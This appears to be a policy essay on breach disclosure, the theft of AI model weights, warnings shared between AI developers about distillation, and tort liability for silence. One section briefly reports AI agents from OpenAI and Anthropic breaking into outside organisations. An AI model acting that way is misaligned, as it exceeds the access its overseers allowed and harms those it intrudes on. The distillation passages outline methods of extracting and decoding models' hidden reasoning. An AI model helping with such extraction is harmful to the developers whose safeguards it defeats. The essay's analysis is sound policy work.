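Yahoo kept secret a data theft that affected more than 500 million users. According to the SEC (2018), Yahoo's security team knew within days of the December 2014 intrusion that Russian hackers had taken what the team called the company's "crown jewels", including usernames, email addresses and phone numbers. Hackers had also taken data on all three billion Yahoo accounts in August 2013, but Yahoo said it learned of that theft only in late 2016, when the police showed it some of the data.

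Yahoo told the police and warned 26 users the hackers had targeted. It did not tell its other users until September 2016, while it was selling its main business to Verizon. In the meantime the hackers, who American prosecutors say worked with two Russian intelligence officers, kept getting into accounts, including those of journalists and government officials. Changing an account's password apparently blocked their method, so warning all users would probably have protected many of them.

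Yahoo may not have hidden the theft deliberately. According to Fortune (2018), the SEC alleged that senior managers failed to investigate it fully. A review for Yahoo's board found no deliberate suppression but concluded that the company's lawyers had known enough to ask more questions. The general counsel resigned. Evidently, a breach can stay secret for nearly two years because the people who understand it aren't the ones who decide whether to disclose it.

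Yahoo's successor, Altaba, paid a $35 million penalty over Yahoo's alleged failure to disclose a data breach. This was the SEC's first such case against a listed company, according to the law firm Davis Polk's *With $35 Million Fine, SEC Shows Late Cyberbreach Disclosure Can Result in Enforcement*. Yahoo had already agreed to pay shareholders $80 million, and Verizon cut its purchase price for Yahoo's business by $350 million. Shearman & Sterling's *SEC Issues $35 Million Fine For Alleged Failure To Disclose Data Breach* notes that Yahoo lost nearly $1.3 billion in market value when it announced the theft.

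These sums are a weak deterrent. Suppose the news of a breach costs a company *D* whenever it comes out, and getting caught hiding it costs an extra *E*. Hiding the breach costs less on average if the chance of getting caught is below *D*/(*D* + *E*). If *D* is $1.3 billion and *E* is the penalty plus the shareholder settlement, that threshold is about 92%. Adding all of Verizon's price cut to *E* lowers it to about 74%. These figures are rough, because share prices recover and also fall for other reasons. But a company that cared only about money would prefer to disclose only if it was fairly sure of getting caught.

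### Uber

In November 2016 two hackers emailed Joe Sullivan, Uber's chief security officer, to say they had found a way into the company's data. They had copied the details of 57 million people, including the licence numbers of about 600,000 drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through a programme that rewards people for reporting software flaws, and had them sign agreements that falsely stated they had taken no data.

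Sullivan had an unusually strong reason to keep quiet. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and he had testified to the agency about the company's security ten days before. Uber's new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, disclosed the theft a year later and fired Sullivan.

Uber said it had seen no fraud linked to the stolen data. However, the same hackers moved on within weeks to Lynda.com, a training website, where they stole data and tried to extort money from its owner, LinkedIn. An immediate report to the police might have stopped them, though the police would have had only weeks to act.

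Uber paid $148 million to settle with the American states. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision (concealing a known felony). He received three years' probation. The appeals court upheld his conviction in March 2025 (McKeown, 2025, *USA v. Sullivan*) and refused to rehear the case that November. In March 2026 Sullivan asked the Supreme Court to review it.

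McKeown wrote that the verdict underscored "the importance of transparency even in failure situations", especially when those failures are under federal investigation, as quoted in The Record's *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan*. Sullivan's crimes went beyond staying silent, because he hid the theft from officials who were already investigating Uber's security and helped disguise what the hackers had done. An AI developer that discovered a theft of weights, fixed the security flaw and told nobody probably wouldn't have committed either offence. The case may still make security chiefs less willing to take part in a cover-up, since Sullivan was convicted personally.

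### DigiNotar and the forged certificates

The DigiNotar breach is the closest parallel to the theft of a model, because the intruder left with something he could use against other people, and the company didn't tell those who could have defended them. DigiNotar was a Dutch company that issued the certificates websites use to prove their identity. Browsers trusted about 600 such companies, so an intruder at any one of them could forge a certificate for Google. If he could also redirect internet traffic, he could pose as Gmail, and users would see the usual padlock.

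*Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the attack for the Dutch government. The intruder got into DigiNotar's network on 17 June 2011 and issued his first forged certificate on 10 July. On 19 July DigiNotar repaired a routine check that had stopped working, and the check immediately revealed certificates that didn't match the company's records. DigiNotar revoked the forgeries it could find, discovered more over the following week and consulted an outside security firm. On 28 July it found that someone in Iran had tried to verify one of the forged certificates. Even so, by the end of the month its staff believed they had contained the intrusion.

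They had missed a certificate for Google. From 4 August, attackers used it on a large scale against people in Iran, and could probably read their emails and steal their passwords. Many browsers check with the issuing company that a certificate is still valid, so the victims' browsers sent DigiNotar more than 650,000 requests, from 298,140 internet addresses, about 95% of them in Iran. Its server replied each time that the certificate was good, which was then the standard response for an unknown serial number.

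The attack ended because Google's Chrome browser made an extra check on Google's own certificates. On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted the resulting warning on a support forum. The German government's cyber-response team alerted its Dutch counterpart, which contacted DigiNotar. The company revoked the certificate on 29 August, 41 days after it learned of the intrusion.

The Dutch government used DigiNotar's certificates for its own online services, but it too first learned of the problem from the Germans. The interior and justice ministers said so in a letter to parliament, Tweede Kamer's *Informatie- en communicatietechnologie (ICT)* (2011).

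DigiNotar's parent company, VASCO, gave only a partial explanation. In *DigiNotar reports security incident* (2011), VASCO stated that DigiNotar had followed all relevant rules and that an outside audit in July had concluded that every forged certificate had been revoked. Both claims could be true. European law then required only telecoms companies to report security breaches, as the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, noted in *Operation Black Tulip*. DigiNotar also had a commercial reason to stay silent, since a certificate company's business depends on trust, but nobody seems to have shown that this drove the decision.

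### Whether browser makers could have blocked the attack

The response to a similar attack four months earlier gives some idea of what browser makers could have done. On 15 March 2011 an attacker, possibly the same one, obtained nine forged certificates through a partner of Comodo, a much larger certificate company. Comodo discovered this almost at once and told Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, the next day. On 22 March Mozilla released an update that blocked the certificates, according to its *Comodo Certificate Issue* (2011).

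If DigiNotar had told Mozilla on 19 July and Mozilla had worked equally fast, a similar block would have been ready on 25 July, ten days before the mass attack. But it would have covered only the certificates that DigiNotar knew about, which didn't include the Google one. To stop the attack, browser makers would have had to reject every recent DigiNotar certificate or stop trusting the company altogether. They stopped trusting it in September, but they might not have done so in July over a problem that DigiNotar thought it had solved.

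A simpler remedy came two days after the security company Fox-IT started work at DigiNotar on 30 August, when the server began reporting as revoked any certificate missing from its list of valid ones. If it had done this in July, browsers that checked with the server and acted on the result would have rejected the Google certificate, even if nobody knew it existed. ENISA judged that immediate reporting and a swift response would have "limited the impact considerably". This is probably right, but it assumes that browser makers or officials would have asked harder questions than the firm DigiNotar consulted in July.

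It is unclear how much harm the delay did. ENISA repeated a claim by Mikko Hypponen, of the security company F-Secure, that activists had died because of the delay, but no one appears to have publicly documented such a death.

The delay also made things worse in the Netherlands. Officials had to replace certificates in a hurry, and asked Microsoft to hold back a Dutch software update that might have cut off websites and links between computers. With six weeks' notice, they could have switched suppliers in a more orderly way. They might still have wasted some of that time. Van der Meulen (2013), in *DigiNotar*, argues that the problem became a disaster partly because there was no effective plan.

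### How DigiNotar paid for its silence

Browser makers punished DigiNotar far more severely than the courts did. Mozilla permanently removed it from the list of companies whose certificates Firefox accepts. Mozilla's *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* lists three reasons, the first being DigiNotar's failure to notify. Some of the forged certificates were for Mozilla's own website. A Dutch court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, three weeks after the news broke. Prosecutors investigated whether it had been negligent, but the inquiry ended without suspects, according to Computable.

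Comodo survived, and Mozilla contrasted its prompt report with DigiNotar's silence. This suggests that companies benefit from reporting breaches promptly, but Comodo had other advantages. It knew which certificates were forged, and it had roughly a quarter of the world market, so rejecting all its certificates would have broken many websites. A leading AI developer might be similarly hard to punish, because so many businesses depend on its models.

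Mozilla also kept the Comodo forgeries from the public, though for a much shorter time. It said nothing until its update was ready, partly because it feared the attackers would block the update. Within days it called this "the wrong decision", because users could have taken precautions in the meantime.

Six weeks' notice would achieve less with a stolen model than it could have with DigiNotar, because browser updates can block fraudulent certificates but can't make a stolen model useless. Still, a developer could easily repeat DigiNotar's misjudgement and sincerely but wrongly believe that a thief had failed to copy its weights. DigiNotar relied on records kept on servers that the intruder controlled, and investigators later found signs that he had tampered with the records.

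### OpenAI's intrusion of 2023

Early in 2023 a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work, and stole details about the company's technology. The hacker didn't reach the systems where OpenAI builds its models. The company told its board, and told its staff in April 2023, but didn't tell the public or the FBI. The New York Times reported the break-in on 4 July 2024.

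SecurityWeek's *Hacker Stole Secrets From OpenAI* gives OpenAI's reasons for keeping the breach secret. The hacker had taken no information about customers or partners, and the company believed he was acting alone, with no known link to a foreign government. It therefore saw no threat to national security.

The break-in led Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI employee, to warn the board that the company wasn't doing enough to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. OpenAI dismissed him in 2024. He said he was fired for leaking other information and called the dismissal politically motivated. OpenAI denied that his security concerns were the reason.

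OpenAI's silence towards the public seems defensible, since outsiders could have done little about some stolen forum posts, and nobody has traced any harm to the delay. Not telling the FBI is harder to justify, because the FBI may have evidence that a company lacks about whether a hacker works for a foreign government.

OpenAI's reasoning would be dangerous if a developer applied it to a theft of weights. The developer could use it to justify telling no one, because weights aren't customer data and a spy may well look like a lone hacker at first.

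### How quickly developers gave notice in 2026

Developers disclosed some incidents much faster in 2026. In these cases their own AI agents had broken into other organisations, so the developers were responsible for the intrusions rather than victims of them.

| Incident | When the developer learned of it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, July | 20 July | Within days |
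| OpenAI's agents get into an Australian Medicare portal, June | August | 10 September |
| Anthropic's models break into three organisations, from April | 24 July | From 27 July, and the public on 30 July |

OpenAI was much slower to tell the Australian government than to tell Hugging Face. It took between 10 and 40 days to give notice, depending on when in August it learned of the Medicare access. Even 10 days is twice as long as the EU's code of practice allows for reporting a theft of weights.

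One possible reason is that Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, before OpenAI connected it with its own agents. People were already looking for the culprit, so OpenAI would have struggled to keep its role secret for long. OpenAI faced no such pressure over the Medicare portal. But it was also reviewing many other incidents by then, and may have needed time to work out what its agents had done.

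Anthropic told organisations about break-ins they hadn't noticed, which is evidence against a purely cynical explanation. Other companies have also volunteered bad news, as FireEye did when hackers stole its tools. Some companies can be trusted to disclose some incidents, but a hospital can't know in advance which companies or which incidents.

### The secrets that never came out

All these cases eventually became public, which makes it hard to say how often secrecy does harm. Suppose companies conceal 100 breaches, of which 20 hurt somebody outside the company. If half of the harmful breaches are later revealed, but only a tenth of the harmless ones, the public will hear of 18. Ten of those, or 56%, will have been harmful, although the share among all 100 is 20%.

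Known cases could also understate the harm caused by secrecy. DigiNotar's breach came to light because a browser warning identified the forged certificate. An attack made with a stolen model would trigger no such warning, so the most harmful concealed thefts of weights could be among the hardest to discover.

So the known cases can't establish how often companies hide breaches or how much harm the average delay does. They are better evidence of how companies decide whether to disclose. Managers at Yahoo didn't properly investigate what their security team had found, Sullivan had reason to worry about his own testimony, and DigiNotar wrongly thought the danger had passed. Companies can't be relied on to catch such mistakes themselves, so they shouldn't be the only ones who decide whether to keep a breach secret.

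A duty to report every probable theft of weights confidentially would at least let someone with less to lose decide whether to disclose it. Officials could also count the thefts that never became public, as the CDC does with missing pathogens.

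## Whether competing AI developers warn one another

A thief who steals one AI developer's weights may well target another developer next. Only a few companies have weights worth stealing, and they hire from the same pool of engineers and use many of the same suppliers. An intruder who got in through a contractor's account could try that contractor's account at a competitor a week later. If warned, the competitor could close the account the same day. A competitor is also one of the few recipients that could use details a wider notice should leave out, such as how the thief got in.

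But a victim is probably least willing to tell its competitors. A competitor's sales staff could hint to customers that the victim can't protect its models, and the news might reach investors before the victim was ready. Some competitors are also investors and suppliers. Amazon and Google sell their own models, but both have invested in Anthropic and rent computers to it.

Developers should agree, before any theft occurs, to warn each other if their model weights are stolen. Suppose six developers are equally likely to be robbed first, and a warning costs the victim $100 million in lost business but saves each of the other five $30 million. Before the theft, each developer has a five-in-six chance of gaining $30 million and a one-in-six chance of losing $100 million, so it expects to gain about $8 million from the agreement. Once a developer has been robbed, it faces the whole $100 million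 cost and gets only the hope of future warnings in return, so it would be tempted to break the agreement.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members have agreed

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, signed an agreement to share information in March 2025. They are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists what they may share:

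- **Weaknesses in models**, such as jailbreaks (ways of getting round a model's safeguards) and poisoned training data.
- **Threats**, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it. Members can share the names of suspected attackers, their methods and technical clues.
- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as hacking, acting autonomously or helping to make biological weapons.

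A theft of weights would fit the second category. Members may use what they receive only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring or fix the same weakness in their own systems. They may not use a warning to win customers, though the victim would struggle to prove that a competitor had started a rumour.

The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum has announced no duty to warn and no deadline. It has also published little about the results. The Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* (February 2026) says that members have shared security flaws and collections of jailbreaks, and that this has helped them make their models safer. It doesn't give the number of warnings, how quickly they were delivered, or any example of a warning stopping an attack. Sharing jailbreaks is weak evidence that members would report a theft within a day, because a list of jailbreaks is still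 useful a month later.

The agreement also leaves out some likely targets. SpaceXAI, which makes the Grok models, isn't among the six members. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and is considering how to share with governments.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary sharing separate from compulsory reporting. It argues that companies will "rationally limit what they share" if telling each other about a problem means they must also report it to a regulator. This is plausible for jailbreaks and near misses, although an industry body has an interest in narrow reporting duties. The argument is weaker for theft, because if the law required a developer to report a probable theft to officials anyway, warning competitors would create no extra duty.

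### Antitrust law and the 2015 Act

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, particularly on prices or on which customers to serve, but exchanging facts about an intruder is usually safe. In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of cyber-threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. The risk is greater if companies also agree on how to respond. One developer can tell another that a thief got in through a particular contractor, but if developers all agree to drop that contractor, the contractor could accuse them of a boycott.

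The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the remaining doubt. It lets companies share threat information with the government and with each other, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026) explains. The Act exempts this sharing from antitrust law and keeps commercial information given to the government confidential, according to Wiley Rein's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September* (2026). It also protects companies from some lawsuits and limits how regulators can use the information companies share, as Mayer Brown's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 Lapses* (2025) notes.

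The Act is in force as of late November 2026, but only until 11 December. It has already lapsed twice:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The Act expired |
| Autumn 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026, as part of the deal to reopen the government |
| 30 January 2026 | It expired again |
| 3 February 2026 | President Trump signed an extension to 30 September, backdated to the first lapse |
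| September 2026 | Congress extended it to 11 December |

Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to extend the protections to 2035 through the annual defence bill (DiMolfetta, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*, 2026). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible Senate committee, has blocked a long extension because he wants the law to address his concerns about free speech (Federal News Network, *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December*, 2026).

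Another lapse might discourage a developer from warning its competitors about a theft, even though Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) judged that the one in autumn 2025 had a limited effect on sharing. Companies were mostly exchanging routine warnings then, whereas a developer that discovered a theft on 12 December would be deciding whether to tell its competitors about the worst security failure in its history. Its lawyers might well advise it to wait for Congress, which backdated the protection once but could not be counted on to do so again.

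Copying weights from a developer's servers without permission is plainly a security breach. The Act applies less clearly to distillation, or training one model on another's answers, because it doesn't cover conduct that only breaks a consumer's terms of service. Companies that distil models often also use false identities and get round technical barriers, so the exclusion may not apply, but it still gives cautious lawyers reason to worry.

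In *Written Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), Meserole, who runs the Forum, asked for clearer guidance on what antitrust and export-control law lets companies share, especially about distillation. Legis1 reported him saying at the June hearing that antitrust constraints had prevented even basic conversations about how to counter distillation. But according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*, which cited Bloomberg, the three companies had been sharing information through the Forum since at least April to detect distillation. Both accounts could be true if the companies compared suspicious activity but avoided discussing a joint response.

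In *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, Representative Latta of Ohio proposed an antitrust exemption for companies that exchange information about AI security risks in good faith and only for security purposes. The wording would probably cover information about stolen weights as well as about distillation.

### How developers and officials shared warnings about distillation

Distillation is the best available test of whether competitors warn each other, because the same companies have copied from several developers. Six Chinese companies have collected answers from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026). The companies spread their requests across several providers to avoid detection and switch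 automatically to another route when one is blocked.

Developers could defeat this tactic by pooling information. Suppose each developer investigates any group of more than 100 linked accounts. A company that runs 80 accounts at each of three developers would avoid investigation by all three, but if the developers shared their data, they would find 240 linked accounts.

The warnings that became public in 2026 came slowly:

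| When | Who gave the warning | Who received it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | The public | More than a year after the earliest known campaigns |
| By April | OpenAI, Google and Anthropic | Each other, through the Forum | Not public |
| 23 April | The White House | The public, with a promise of intelligence for AI companies | As in February |
| 8 September | The NSA, CISA and the FBI | The public | About two months after the latest activity described |
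| 30 September | OpenAI | The public, and the Forum and government on an unknown date | 64 days after OpenAI stopped the campaign |

In February Anthropic said that Chinese laboratories had exchanged 16 million messages with Claude through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Google described an attack on Gemini that involved 100,000 queries, according to Lawfare. Other developers could learn from these figures roughly how large a campaign could be, but not which accounts to look for.

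In April Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, accused foreign groups based mainly in China of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The administration's plans included sharing intelligence with American AI companies and helping them build joint defences, according to Particle.news' *White House Accuses China of Industrial-Scale Distillation to Copy U.S. AI Models*. It isn't publicly known what intelligence the companies received or when.

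The agencies published their detailed advisory four and a half months later. It named the six companies and urged model developers, cloud providers and resellers to compare suspicious activity. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the signs included accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that immediately reach their limits. The agencies marked the advisory TLP:CLEAR, so developers outside the Forum could use it. The copiers could also read it and program their accounts to take breaks, which is a reason to send the most useful signs privately first.

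OpenAI's notice of 30 September gives the clearest timeline of a single campaign. On 1 July people began trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, which a model works through before it answers. On 24 and 25 July OpenAI logged 16,000 such requests from more than 4,000 users, and by 28 July it had stopped the campaign, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. OpenAI linked a core part of the campaign to people associated with Moonshot, the Chinese company that makes the Kimi models. It said it had shared its findings with the Forum and through government channels, but did not say when.

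The timing of OpenAI's warning to the Forum matters because Anthropic faced a similar trick. Anthropic's September report on misuse described Moonshot saving encrypted pieces of Claude's reasoning and getting Claude to turn them back into readable text in a new session. A warning in July might have helped Anthropic block this sooner, but if OpenAI waited until late September, Anthropic had to discover it without OpenAI's help.

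The government may sometimes know about a campaign before the developer is sure. In an interview on 21 July, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said he couldn't yet tell whether Moonshot had copied from his company's models. The next day, a White House official accused Moonshot of improperly using American models, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI president says Kimi K3 ‘pretty good’*. This doesn't prove that officials had told OpenAI too little, because the accusation covered American models in general and Brockman may just have been careful.

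In early July, outside researchers found that they could feed encrypted reasoning from a developer's best model to one of its weaker models, which would write it out in plain text. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and reported the problem to all three companies. According to Tom's Hardware, the researchers could no longer carry out the same attacks after the companies acknowledged the report. This is good evidence that one private warning can help several developers fix a shared weakness. But the researchers weren't revealing a failure of their own, so they had much less reason to hesitate than a developer would.

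### Whether the copying stopped or moved

Chinese companies reportedly kept copying after OpenAI stopped the July campaign. The Indian Express' *DeepSeek, Moonshot used OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra to train latest models* carried a report by The Information that Moonshot and DeepSeek each released a model in October that relied heavily on answers from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI only began releasing Astra in September, so most of this copying probably happened after the July campaign ended. The report relied on unnamed sources, and the three companies didn't immediately respond to requests for comment.

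Anthropic seems to have had more success. In October it estimated that new measures had cut the data copiers could collect from Claude by about 90% to 99%. There is no public evidence that warnings from competitors contributed to the reduction.

Some of the copying may have moved from Anthropic to OpenAI. The American agencies say Moonshot used a large amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3, and Moonshot's next model reportedly relied on OpenAI's Astra. But Astra was newer, so Moonshot might have wanted its answers even if Claude had stayed easy to copy.

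To measure whether sharing helps, developers would need to publish how long each campaign lasted at each company. OpenAI took 27 days to stop the July campaign. If Anthropic then received OpenAI's clues and stopped the same group in five days, that would suggest the warning had worked, especially if it happened repeatedly. The companies could give these figures to the Forum, which could publish averages without identifying anyone.

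### Why a theft would be harder to share

Developers' willingness to disclose distillation in 2026 is weak evidence that they would tell each other about stolen weights, because the incentives differ. A developer that accuses a foreign competitor of copying its model signals to customers that the model is worth copying and supports its own case for government action. Disclosing a theft of weights would mainly draw attention to the developer's own security.

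A useful warning about theft would also reveal more about the victim than a warning about distillation would. Signs of distillation are mostly in customer accounts, but signs of theft may be in the developer's internal network. To explain how the thief got in, the victim might have to describe which systems hold its weights and who can reach them. A competitor's engineers would still know this information even if the competitor promised to use it only for security.

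Some details might be classified. If the NSA learned of the theft from an informant, the developer might need permission to pass on anything about it. Officials could still send the other developers an unclassified instruction such as "check every login from this contractor since August", but they would have to act quickly, because the thief could already be using the contractor's access elsewhere.

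Congress may change how companies share warnings. The November report by the House Homeland Security Committee and the select committee on China has five groups of recommendations, the longest of which is headed "Share Threat Information and Strengthen Defenses". Its 12 recommendations include banning Chinese models from federal systems, according to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*. The committees were investigating American companies' use of Chinese models, not thefts of American weights, so legislation that follows their priorities could improve warnings about Chinese models without requiring developers to warn each other of a theft.

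The Forum's members could fill part of this gap by agreeing to warn each other within a day of a probable theft. The first message could be short, listing the intruder's server addresses, the supplier or false identity he used, and the dates to check, but not the model he took. The Forum could pass it on without the victim's name, although each recipient could narrow the victim down to five companies. The victim should first ask the FBI whether the warning would spoil an operation, and the FBI should have to answer that day.

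## Whether a developer can be liable for staying silent

A developer that warns nobody of a theft may have to defend its silence in court. Suppose it confirms on 1 March that somebody has copied the weights of a model with strong hacking abilities. It fixes the security flaw the thief used and says nothing for three months. On 20 May criminals use the copy to shut down a hospital's computers. The hospital loses $40 million, and a patient dies when his ventilator stops.

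The hospital and the patient's family could sue the developer for guarding the weights badly, for staying silent about the theft, or for both. No court appears to have decided either kind of claim about a stolen AI model. Under American law, the claim about poor security is probably stronger. To win on the claim about silence, the plaintiffs would have to overcome the general rule that people needn't protect strangers, and then prove that a warning would have helped, which would be difficult.

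### What the hospital would have to prove

Both claims would be for negligence, which is carelessness that harms someone. Negligence is part of tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Tort law covers software unless a statute says otherwise, as Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out. The Florida Supreme Court's *United States of America, Et Al. v. Maureen Stevens, Etc* (2008) lists what a claimant must show:

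- a duty, meaning that the law required the developer to take care to protect people like the claimant
- a breach, meaning that the developer didn't take reasonable care
- causation, meaning that the breach led to the harm, by a route that isn't too remote
- damage, meaning a loss of a kind that the law compensates

A judge normally decides whether there was a duty. If there is enough evidence, a jury decides whether each of the other points is more likely true than not. The claim must succeed on every point, including duty.

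### When the law requires a warning

An American who sees a stranger drowning generally has no legal duty to help. Under section 37 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American case law that courts can follow or ignore, people have no duty to protect others from a danger they didn't create, unless an exception in the Restatement's next sections applies. *Reshaping the Traditional Limits of Affirmative Duties* (Schwartz and Appel, 2011) explains those exceptions.

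The best-known exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 a student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman the psychologist could easily have identified. The campus police briefly detained the student, but nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, which may mean warning them.

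*Tarasoff* would be of limited help to the hospital. The duty in that case came from the psychologist's relationship with his patient, and a developer has no such relationship with a burglar. If the thief was one of the developer's own engineers, the hospital could try section 41, which covers employers as well as therapists. But the victim in *Tarasoff* was also one identifiable person, whereas the thief could attack any of thousands of hospitals. In 1980 the same court refused to extend the duty to a county that had released a young offender who had threatened to kill an unnamed child in his neighbourhood, and who then killed one. The court doubted that a general warning to local parents would have achieved much.

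Section 39 is more promising. It requires anyone whose earlier conduct created a continuing risk of physical harm to take reasonable care to limit that harm, even if the conduct was blameless. A golfer who hits a ball down an empty fairway must still shout if somebody walks into its path. Similarly, a developer that built a dangerous model and guarded it well might still have to warn people once a thief had it. Schwartz and Appel, whose law firm defends companies, argue that parts of the new Restatement dramatically expand liability, but they describe this section as "familiar Restatement territory".

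The developer would reply that the thief created the danger. That defense seems weak if the developer's own tests had shown that the model could break into hospital computer systems, because the developer then knew the model was dangerous and why someone might steal it.

Section 38 lets a court base a duty on a statute that requires someone to act for another person's protection, such as a town's rule that landlords provide working locks. The state AI laws provide little basis for such a duty, since they require a report only after a theft has injured somebody, and only to officials. If legislators removed the injury condition, the hospital could argue that by not reporting the theft, the developer breached a duty to the hospital as well as to the state.

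Much would depend on where the hospital sued. Steenson (2023) says states have differed over the Restatement's approach to duty, and some have specifically rejected it. Arizona is one of these, and in *Quiroz v. Alcoa* (2018) its supreme court held that an employer owed the public no duty over asbestos fibres that workers carried home on their clothes. The court found no special relationship and no public policy that created a duty. A court that takes this view of asbestos from the employer's own workplace would probably not hold a developer liable for harm done by someone who stole its model weights.

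### Stolen dynamite, guns and anthrax

Courts have often had to decide whether the owner of something dangerous is liable after a thief uses it. The cases point in different directions:

| Case | What happened | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Alaska, 1978 | Thieves blew up an explosives store to hide an earlier theft | Owner liable for the property damage, whether or not it was careless |
| Indiana, 1981 | A bomb made with stolen dynamite killed a boy | Owner not liable |
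| Montana, 1996 | Boys took a pistol from an unlocked truck and one shot another | Owner had a duty to store the gun safely but wasn't liable |
| Massachusetts, 2006 | A man took a gun from a house and shot a police officer | Homeowner had a duty, so the claim could continue |
| Florida, 2008 | Someone posted anthrax that allegedly came from a laboratory | Laboratory had a duty, so the claim could continue |

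The Alaska company knew that intruders had broken into its store before, at least six times according to LexPlug's *Yukon Equipment, Inc. v. Fireman's Fund Insurance Co*. The court held that a crime excuses the owner only if it is highly extraordinary. It also applied strict liability, which doesn't require proof of carelessness and which American courts reserve for unusually dangerous activities.

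The Florida case is the best precedent for the hospital. Robert Stevens died in the 2001 anthrax attacks, and his widow sued the government and a private laboratory. The Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public reasonable care against theft, and that the duty grows with the danger. It rejected the argument that she was complaining of a mere failure to act. The court reasoned that a laboratory that doesn't lock up its anthrax is handling it badly, just as a train driver who doesn't blow the whistle is operating the train badly. The hospital could argue that a developer that doesn't report a theft is likewise handling its model weights badly.

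The court didn't decide that question, though. The Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that had sought its opinion, also asked whether a duty arises when a laboratory doesn't respond reasonably to earlier losses. The Florida judges didn't answer because they had already found a duty. They added that potential victims can hardly protect themselves once anthrax is loose. That is a good reason to make laboratories guard anthrax, but not a good reason to make them announce a theft, since the warning would be of little use. A hospital warned that AI model weights had been stolen could at least back up its records. The government settled with Stevens's widow for $2.5 million in 2011, so no jury ever decided whether it had been careless.

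Of the five cases, only the Indiana one is known to have involved a prompt report. A company had about forty sticks of dynamite stolen from its plant in Kentucky and told the federal firearms bureau. About three weeks later a bomb killed Charles Bridges's twelve-year-old son at their home in Indiana. The Indiana Supreme Court's *Bridges v. Kentucky Stone Co., Inc* (1981) restored the trial court's ruling for the company. That ruling had treated careless storage as too remote a cause of the death. The dispute was about storage, so the case doesn't establish that telling the government is enough. But it was hardly obvious whom else the company should have told, and a developer facing the same uncertainty could point to that.

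### Whether three months of silence was unreasonable

If the court finds a duty to warn, the jury must decide whether a reasonable developer would have stayed silent. American courts often compare the burden of a precaution with the harm it could be expected to prevent. In the earlier example, the expected benefit of warning a limited circle far outweighed the burden, even when the chance that a theft had occurred was only about even. By that standard silence looks careless, especially in the hospital's case, where the developer was certain of the theft.

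A developer's best defence for staying silent would be a written request from the FBI to wait while the police prepared a raid. It could also argue that it told the government and left the rest to officials, as the dynamite company did. A developer that stayed silent only to avoid embarrassment would have neither defence.

Industry practice also affects liability. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* is a 2024 RAND primer for developers and policymakers by Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey. Its summary, reproduced in *AI Liability* (2024), says that developers who skip common safety practices are more likely to be negligent, and it recommends strong security for model weights. This helps a hospital argue that a developer's security was inadequate, but it may weaken a claim that the developer should have warned the hospital, because such warnings are not yet common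 practice. Courts can find that an entire industry's practice is negligent, but they do so less readily.

### Proving that a warning would have helped

The claim about silence is weakest on causation. The hospital must first show that the attackers used the stolen model, but a thief's private copy leaves no records with the developer. The hospital must then show that it would have acted on a warning and that doing so would have stopped the attack.

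Suppose there was an 80% chance that the hospital would have acted on a warning and a 60% chance that its precautions would then have worked. The chance that a warning would have prevented the attack is 48%, which is below 50%, so the claim fails. But in failure-to-warn cases, many American courts apply a "heeding presumption", which assumes that people would have followed an adequate warning unless there is evidence that they wouldn't have. The presumption raises the chance to 60%, so the claim succeeds. It developed mainly in cases about product warnings, so the hospital would have to persuade a court to extend it.

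The developer would have good evidence against the presumption. In the Heartbleed experiment, only about one in six of the people who would otherwise have done nothing in the first eight days began repairs because of an email. A hospital would do better to rely on its own history, such as records showing that it had acted on every similar notice in the past two years.

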